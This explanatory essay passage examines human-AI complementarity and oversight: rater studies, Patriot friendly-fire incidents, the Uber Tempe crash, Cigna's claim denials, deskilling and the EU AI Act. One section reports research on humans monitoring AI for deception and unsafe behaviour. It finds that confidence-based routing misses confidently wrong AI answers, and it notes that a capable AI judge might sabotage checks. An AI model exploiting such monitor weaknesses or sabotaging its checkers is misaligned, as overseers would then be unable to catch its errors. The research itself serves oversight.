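Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence score. The verdict alone also seemed to mislead them, but that result could be due to chance. Quotations were the only kind of help that was useful when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because raters who see a quotation still have to decide what it proves.

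With the quotations, majority votes on the 280 sentences were right 84.5% of the time, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because many of the raters had taken part before. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and splitting the work without AI help reached 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than giving them no help. A company that sets up such a system would have to keep testing it as its raters improve.

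### Newer models and harder tasks

Two follow-up studies tried the same approach on more varied tasks, including spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The last column below is the score if someone picked the right answer every time either the people or the AI had it.

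| | People (majority vote) | AI | Best split | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, Gemini's sentences | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | About 78% |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

In both follow-ups, people could have corrected many of the AI's mistakes, but the splitting rules found few of them. The 0.4-point gain in the first is too small to distinguish from chance. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, and the one-point gain in the second is from one of the better ones. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people and the AI.

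Splitting cases by the AI's confidence fails when the AI is confidently wrong. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, people and Sonnet judged whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it as unsafe. On one group of these instructions, people correctly refused 48 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer on every attempt, so a rule based on its consistency never sent those cases to a person.

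AI help also made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, this fell to 20.6%. Their accuracy over all items hardly changed, because they did better where Sonnet was right. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the different kinds of help, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

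Xu and colleagues tried another kind of help, in which the AI broke each task into smaller questions and gave people the ones on which its confidence was low. This worked on some factual tasks but failed at detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

These results are more discouraging than those of the 2025 study, and they come from researchers who would have liked better results. Rishub Jain led all three projects and now works at Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind staff set up to pursue this agenda, according to *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*. The raters were online workers, though, and experts might have caught more. Shi and colleagues also left out tasks that AI already did accurately, so people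 would probably have less to correct in ordinary work. None of the three models was among the strongest available by late 2026, and a stronger one would make fewer mistakes.

### If the AI is the better judge of everything

Jain and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that splitting the work helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on some identifiable group of items. If the AI becomes more accurate on every kind of item, the best rule is to assign them all to the AI.

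One reply is that a less accurate judge can still be useful if its mistakes are independent of the AI's. Suppose an AI judges 95 of 100 yes-or-no items correctly, a person judges 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they disagree on 23 items. The AI is right on 19 of those, so siding with the person would usually be wrong. But the person is right on the other four, so an expert who rechecked only the 23 disputed items could find four of the AI's five mistakes.

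A second AI could check the first one's answers more cheaply than a person could, but its mistakes may overlap more with the first one's. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between the two models, Sonnet and Gemini. On seven of the eight sets of tasks, unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. To keep this advantage, people must give their answers before they see the AI's.

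Jain and colleagues add that a very capable AI judge might sabotage the checking. People can do that too, but institutions have much more experience guarding against dishonest people.

The other reply, from Jain and colleagues, is that people set the standard when the question is what people want, so they are by definition more accurate than any AI. A reader of a forum post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues called this "a convenient assumption on easy problems" that fails on hard ones.

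People can be poor judges of what somebody else wants. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, raters and Sonnet each guessed which of two replies a user had preferred, without seeing the earlier conversation. The raters' majority vote matched the user's choice 46% of the time, and Sonnet's answer matched it 53% of the time. Because people set the standard for a good answer, there is good reason to ask the people a system serves what they prefer, and to have people write the rules that AI judges apply. That is a much weaker reason to pay strangers to rate every answer, since they can only guess what the user wants.

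## Teams in which the human role was unclear

The experiments described so far gave people a definite job, such as rating a sentence or reading a mammogram. Organisations sometimes assign a person to work with a machine without deciding what that person should do. This can leave the person with a nominal role, in which they officially make the decision but lack the time, information or power to change the outcome. This happened, or allegedly happened, in a missile battery, a test car and an insurance company.

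### Patriot missiles in Iraq

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's authorisation to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built for the start of a nuclear war and meant to operate at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and mistaken identity is much more likely.

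During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Three airmen died.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. A Patriot crew saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, got no reply and fired.

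The battery crew had almost no information to check the symbol against, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal, which all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. The software also defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, to cover weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

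The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had under ten seconds. They may be counting from different moments. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

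After this, commanders wanted a person to check before any launch, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. But they left the system in automatic mode. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and the tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley reports that the director only meant to prepare. In automatic mode, however, the first launcher to become ready would fire, and the director, who was supposed to provide the human check, either didn't know or didn't remember this. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

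The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and a crew that trusted every alarm would fire at about four friendly aircraft.

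The Army expected operators to handle whatever the system couldn't. According to Hawley's 2007 report, it had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train crews for them, or how reliable the crew and the software would be together. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't cover this, so they had no particular reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

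US Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was based on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible, as Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

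### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch both the road and the software and take over in an emergency.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian In Fatal Crash*.

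With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not avoid it within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to step in. But the system was not designed to alert her, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings (Connecticut Public, 2018).

An alert driver needs about a second to start braking, so an operator who waited for the software to recognise the emergency had no realistic chance of braking in time. Watching the road would have given the operator several seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. Video shows that she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators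 that she had been monitoring the software's display and had not used either of her phones until she called 911.

Uber had also removed two safeguards that might have helped. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. It had also gone from two operators per car to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody in the car to notice if she stopped watching. A camera recorded the operator, but the company rarely checked the footage. At the time of the crash, Vasquez was on her second lap of a fixed route, and the software had been driving for about 19 minutes. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that usually works.

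The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but Vasquez, the operator, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Insurance claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

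Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical judgment. Cigna's system, PxDx, instead compared each test or procedure with a list of the conditions for which Cigna had approved it. If the two didn't match, the claim went to a doctor, who signed the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign fifty.

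One of those denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary, although it had confirmed the deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient would normally need a test to have one on record. Cigna paid after an outside doctor read the file and found the test justified. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so most wrong denials would probably have stood.

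Cigna told ProPublica it was incorrect to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review comes after treatment, so no one loses care. In court, it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

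The patients who sued have had mixed success. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge found no evidence that PxDx had handled the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, but let the case continue. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a schedule under which the two sides would still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The central allegation, that doctors signed without reviewing anything, remains unproven in court.

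### Why the people couldn't help

A lack of time and a lack of information need different remedies. With an extra minute, the Patriot crew might have seen the Tornado's track change. The Cigna doctors needed both more time and more information. Former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent for automatic denial lacked even the patient's gender, so an hour with the same batch would have helped little without the patients' files. The doctors would also have needed more than 1.2 seconds to make much use of a file.

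Cigna's doctors also complained about time in a different kind of review, which decides in advance whether the insurer will cover an expensive treatment and had a target of four minutes per case. An article republished by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance, quotes a former Cigna doctor whose colleagues told her they couldn't do a good job in that time. Even at four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours instead of 100.

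All of these people seem to have had the formal authority to refuse. The Patriot crew could have held fire, Vasquez could have braked, and Cigna's doctors could presumably have declined to sign. But refusing can be dangerous or difficult. A missile crew that hesitates over a real missile may die. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared, which gave them little encouragement to stop and open a file. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to go against a "mandatory" label.

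People also need to know what counts as a good reason to override. The Army has since taught Patriot crews how to question the system's classifications, which gives them something specific to look for. Permission to override does little good by itself. The bail judges were free to ignore the algorithm, and most of them did worse than it did.

Boredom may be the hardest problem to fix. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very bad at this kind of supervision and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. If so, telling operators to pay attention won't help much. Uber's later changes were more promising. The company put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention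 in real time and let Volvo's emergency braking work while the software was driving.

### Skills that fade

Even a person with enough time and information may be out of practice. Hawley argues that the Army cut crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War because it trusted the automation, although an automated system often needs operators with more expertise. The operators handle only the difficult cases and get little practice with them.

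The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera inside the bowel to look for precancerous growths called adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor could use the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

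The researchers compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after.

| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

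The study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI or never see it, so anything else that changed over those months could have lowered detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also found it surprising that such experienced doctors would lose skill in three months.

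The last row of the table adds to these doubts. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of software helps doctors find more adenomas, but these doctors found fewer with it than they had without it a few months earlier. The patients or the pace of work may have changed, or the doctors' own performance may have fallen so far that the AI only partly made up for the drop.

A fall in detection could mean that the doctors had got used to waiting for the software to mark adenomas and searched less carefully on days without it, rather than that they had forgotten how to recognise one. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but just as bad for a patient examined without the software. The study makes skill loss a plausible risk that hospitals should monitor, but it is too weak to show how large the risk is.

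### Who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In this comparison, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

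One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to fly it by hand. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish argues that automation helped cause those errors, because it left pilots with little practice at flying manually and they then had to take over at a very difficult moment.

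The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument quite well, since Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was the only person convicted of a crime. But she could have been watching the road, so the argument is more persuasive as a complaint about how people divide the blame than as a defence of everything she did. Uber's decisions had made an inattentive operator more dangerous.

The other incidents fit this pattern less well. The crew that shot down the Tornado escaped blame, and the patients' lawsuits over PxDx are against Cigna rather than the doctors who signed. Investigators often look beyond the operator, as the Ministry of Defence did when it listed eight contributing factors for the Tornado, including the software's design and the aircraft's faulty equipment. The nearest human therefore doesn't always get the blame, though the risk is common and probably greatest when that person has also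 done something visibly wrong.

### Laws that require a human

Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies ask of them. Green also concluded that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the person in charge instead of dealing with the algorithm's problems.

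Green wrote about governments, but the allegations against Cigna describe much the same thing. State law required a doctor's review, and a doctor signed each denial. If the allegations are true, the signature made an automatic denial look like a medical judgment. Without the doctors, regulators would have had to ask openly whether an insurer may deny claims by matching them against a list.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This process would be slow and would block some useful systems, but it would stop an agency from treating a person's presence as proof of safety.

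The European Union's AI Act takes another approach. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces
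- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Together, the two articles require much more than a formal sign-off, but they set no minimum time for a decision and don't expressly require anyone to test whether the overseers catch errors. Overseers can also be aware of automation bias and still be swayed by it.

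The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Under changes that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 would probably not have applied to any of the three incidents, even in Europe. The Act excludes military systems and leaves most of the rules for cars to separate vehicle laws. It lists health insurance pricing as high-risk but not claims handling, and a simple list of approved tests might not count as AI.

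Green's objection doesn't mean organisations should remove the human. After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, and the NTSB approved of Uber's return to two operators. Both bodies thought a person could prevent such accidents under better conditions. Van Terheyden's case also supports keeping a human check, since an outside doctor who had the patient's record and did not work for Cigna overturned the denial. The essay's proposal to take doctors out of some decisions would have to include someone to do this job when an AI system is wrong.

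But more human control doesn't automatically help. In 2006 the Army tested upgraded Patriot software, along with a new command centre meant to give operators a better picture of the sky. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The crews had completed their training without reaching the required level of performance. In a later paper, Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the official policy on human control.

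### What a clear role specifies

An organisation that wants a person to be a real check on a machine should be able to write down the following before anyone starts work:

1. Which errors the person is there to catch. "Whatever the system can't handle" is too vague to train for.
2. What the person can see that doesn't come from the machine, such as the road, the patient's file or a link to headquarters.
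3. How long the person has, measured under working conditions, and what happens if they do nothing. Patriot in automatic mode fires, and Uber's car kept going. If the time is too short for a human decision, the safe action has to be the automatic one.
4. What counts as a good reason to override, and whose permission the person needs. Performance targets should not punish someone for stopping to check.
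5. What each command does in each mode, so that an order to get ready can't turn out to be an order to fire.
6. How the person keeps in practice, including regular work without the machine and rehearsals of rare failures.
7. Who checks that the person is catching errors, and how often. Uber had the footage and Cigna had the timings, so both companies could have seen how much attention their people were paying.
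8. Who answers for a failure. The person should answer for what they could have prevented, and the organisation for the conditions in which it put them.

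## Finding out in advance who is better at what

Before an organisation relies on people to catch an AI's errors, it should find out whether they can. It can often do this from past cases, if someone recorded what the person concluded, what the AI concluded and what turned out to be true.

### When overriding the AI pays

Suppose an AI is more accurate than the person using it, and the two always keep an answer they agree on. Campagner and colleagues proved that the team is then more accurate than either member alone if and only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they override the AI.

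This follows from simple counting. The team's answers differ from the AI's only where the person overrides it. A correct override puts the team one right answer ahead of the AI, and a harmful override puts it one behind:

$$\text{team} - \text{AI} = \text{correct overrides} - \text{harmful overrides}$$

If correct overrides outnumber harmful ones, the team has beaten the AI and therefore also the less accurate human. In the invented example of 100 cases, the human made six correct overrides and eight harmful ones, so the team got two fewer answers right than the AI.

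Campagner and colleagues compared this condition with the results of seven medical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one study, radiologists judged knee MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. In another, endoscopists judged video clips of bowel growths with advice from a real one.

| | Knee MRI | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
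| Judgments | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Team | 77% | 80% |
| Correct overrides | 202 | 954 |
| Harmful overrides | 238 | 251 |
| Accepted corrections | 46 | 827 |
| Correct answers given up for the AI's wrong one | 21 | 540 |

The radiologists overrode the AI 440 times and were right in only 46% of those cases, which left the team with 36 fewer right answers than the AI. They also dropped an answer they and the AI had agreed on 12 times, nearly always a correct one, and so lost another ten. In total, the team got 46 fewer right answers than the AI, although it did slightly better than the radiologists alone.

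The endoscopists were more accurate than their AI, so their main task was to improve on their own answers. To do that, they had to gain more by accepting the AI's corrections than they lost by accepting its wrong advice. They gained 827 correct answers and lost 540. They were also right 79% of the time when they overrode the AI, so the team was more accurate than either the endoscopists or the AI alone.

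The endoscopists showed much more automation bias than the radiologists. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer 36% of the time, compared with 9% for the radiologists. But they also accepted 77% of the AI's valid corrections, while the radiologists accepted only 16%.

#### The dominance trap

In four of the seven studies, the AI was clearly more accurate than the clinicians, and the team never beat it. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, so the team loses what the people could have added.

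The pattern is worth knowing about, but the explanation doesn't fit the counts well. In all four studies, clinicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer at least 84% of the time, so the AI hardly discouraged them. They did worse than the AI because they also often overrode it when it was right.

A simpler explanation is that a better AI is right in more of the disagreements. The AI was right in 56% of disagreements in the knee study and 42% in the bowel study. Habitually trusting your own judgment over the AI's therefore helps when the AI is weak and hurts when it is strong, even if you are equally good at your job in both cases. People need to override the AI more selectively as it improves.

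Seven studies are also too few to establish a general rule. All four failures used simulated advice, and both studies with a real AI tool were successes, so something other than the AI's strength may explain the results.

### Why accuracy figures can't guarantee a gain

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no rule for combining a person's probability with an AI's, such as averaging them, is safe in every situation, even if both probabilities are reliable. An organisation that uses such a rule may therefore still need to do this counting.

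They assume that both forecasters are calibrated, which means that 60% of the cases to which either one gives a 60% chance turn out positive. Combining the forecasts of two calibrated forecasters can still mislead, as the following table shows with invented numbers. A doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient is ill.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
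| 60 | 20% | 20% | Healthy |
| 15 | 60% | 20% | Ill |
| 15 | 20% | 60% | Ill |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | Healthy |

The doctor gives 75 patients a 20% chance of being ill, and 15 of them are ill. The doctor gives the other 25 patients a 60% chance, and 15 of them are ill. Both estimates match the actual rates exactly, so the doctor is calibrated, and the AI is calibrated in the same way. If each calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50%, each classifies 75 of the 100 patients correctly.

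Averaging the two estimates gets only 60 patients right, fewer than either the doctor or the AI does alone. When one estimate is 60% and the other 20%, the average is 40%, so all 30 ill patients count as healthy. The ten patients with two estimates of 60% count as ill, but they are healthy. Following whichever of the two is more confident gives the same result, because 20% is further from 50% than 60% is.

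(This doesn't contradict the rule that makes averaging attractive in forecasting. The average here has a slightly better Brier score than either forecaster, 0.168 compared with 0.18. Its probabilities are better, but the yes-or-no decisions that follow from them are worse.)

Peng and colleagues proved that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will in some situation be less accurate than the worse of the two forecasters, unless the rule practically always follows the same one.

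They found one exception, which is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated forecaster who is completely certain, giving a probability of 0% or 100%. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because the few mistakes may all occur when the other forecaster disagrees. The exception allows an arrangement in which one member of the team decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors.

The theorem concerns guarantees and doesn't show that combining judgments usually fails. The pattern in my table would be unusual in a hospital, where a patient is normally more likely to be ill when both the doctor and the AI suspect it than when only one does. But a hospital with records of both estimates and the outcomes would soon notice the pattern, and could make the right decision for all 100 patients by treating only those on whom the doctor and the AI disagreed. Without such records, it would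 need some other reason to trust a rule for combining the estimates, such as good evidence that the doctor and the AI make independent mistakes.

### Information overlap

Whether a second opinion is worth having depends heavily on where it comes from. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse this using information overlap, the share of what the AI knows about a case that the human knows already:

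$$\lambda = \frac{\text{clues that both the AI and the human have}}{\text{all the AI's clues}}$$

They give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one by itself means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people are so common that most flags are false alarms. If the doctor and the AI rely on separate evidence, two flags together mean an 83.1% chance, which might justify a risky treatment that a single flag could not.

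But if the AI's flag is based on something the doctor has already seen, the flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who counts it as separate evidence makes the same mistake as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment.

#### How double-counting changes the best arrangement

Amin and colleagues work out what this mistake costs in a simple model. A person and an AI estimate some quantity from clues that are all equally informative. The person knows how reliable each of them is but wrongly assumes that they have no clues in common. Let $h$ be the number of clues the person has, $a$ the number the AI has, and $p$ the value, in clues, of what everybody knew beforehand. The team's average squared error is then proportional to

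$$\frac{1}{p+h+a} + \frac{2\lambda a}{(p+h+a)^2}$$

The first part is what the error would be if no clue appeared twice, and the second is the extra error from overlap. The person alone has an error of $1/(p+h)$, and the AI alone has an error of $1/(p+a)$.

Suppose the person has ten clues and the background knowledge is worth another ten. If an AI has five clues and the person already has four of them, the AI raises the person's error by about 6%, because counting those four twice does more harm than the new clue does good. If the person already has only one of the AI's five clues, the error falls by about 14%.

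The best arrangement therefore depends on both the overlap and the AI's strength. The next table applies the model's formulas to a task where background knowledge is worth as much as the person's own clues. The numbers in the last three columns are the AI's clues as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
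| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

With low overlap, even a weak AI helps, and the team does better than the person or the AI alone until the AI becomes much stronger than the person. With medium overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. As the AI improves, the team is best for a fairly short period before the AI alone overtakes it. With high overlap, the team is never best, and the organisation should switch straight from the person to the AI once the AI is better.

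In every row the AI alone eventually does best, but only because the person keeps failing to allow correctly for the overlap. Somebody who did so could always do at least as well with both sources as with one. Training people to do this would delay the point at which automation is best, and an interface that separates new information from old might do the same. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss rather than what they already know.

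The model is a good way to think about the problem, but it shouldn't be used to set thresholds for a real hospital. It leaves out other mistakes, such as giving the AI's evidence too little weight. Amin and colleagues also leave measuring overlap in real work to future research.

They expect overlap to stay roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same kind of source. A model that gets more out of medical records will find more clues, but the doctor will already have known about the same proportion of them as before. Overlap can change suddenly if the AI gets a new source, such as a recording of the consultation.

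### Testing for knowledge the AI lacks

An organisation can't usually list everyone's clues, but it can test whether its experts know anything useful that is missing from the data an algorithm would use. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose an audit that works as follows:

1. Collect past cases with the data available to the algorithm, the expert's judgment and the outcome.
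2. Match the cases in pairs that are identical, or nearly so, in that data.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two expert judgments, then count how many judgments in the whole set are wrong.
4. Repeat the swapping many times. If the experts' real judgments have fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the experts were using something outside the data.

An algorithm that uses only the recorded data can't distinguish between two patients whose data are identical. If a doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home, and across many such pairs these decisions are right far more often than chance would explain, the doctor must know something that isn't in the data.

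Alur, Laine and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

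Judged on accuracy alone, the score would have looked better than the doctors. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But that rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed care, compared with about 1% for the doctors. A more cautious rule, admitting anyone with a score above 1, would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed care and been right 60% of the time, still more often than the doctors.

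The audit's results were more favorable to the doctors. The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts used to calculate the score. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have caused more errors in 42 pairs and fewer in only two. It would have made no difference in the rest, for example because the doctors had admitted both patients. A split of 42 to two would almost never happen by chance.

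The doctors therefore knew something that no algorithm could have learned from those nine facts. Alur, Laine and colleagues mention blood-thinning drugs as one possibility, because these drugs make bleeding more dangerous and the score doesn't include them.

The evidence that this knowledge exists is strong, but the amount is modest. The doctors made about 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients than tossing a coin within each pair would have produced. They might have shown more knowledge if they hadn't admitted nearly everyone. A hospital might capture the same knowledge by adding a question about blood thinners to the score, which would shrink the doctors' advantage.

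#### How much the knowledge is worth

The audit gives a yes-or-no answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, show how to put a value on what each member could add. Their method also uses past cases, along with a payoff for each combination of decision and outcome. In their example, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella has a payoff of −100, and carrying one on a dry day has a payoff of −50.

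The analyst first fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the AI's predictions alone, uses it to pick the best decision for each case, and adds up the payoffs. The analyst then repeats this with the people's decisions as an extra input. Any increase in the total payoff is what the people could add to the AI. To measure what the AI could add to the people, the analyst starts with the people's decisions and adds the AI's predictions.

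The result is an upper limit because it assumes somebody combines the two ideally. Even so, it seems useful for choosing an AI. In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people improved more with a model that had more information to add to their own decisions.

### Deciding who gets which case

People who add something overall may add it only in certain cases. A deferral rule needs to identify those cases before anyone knows the outcome.

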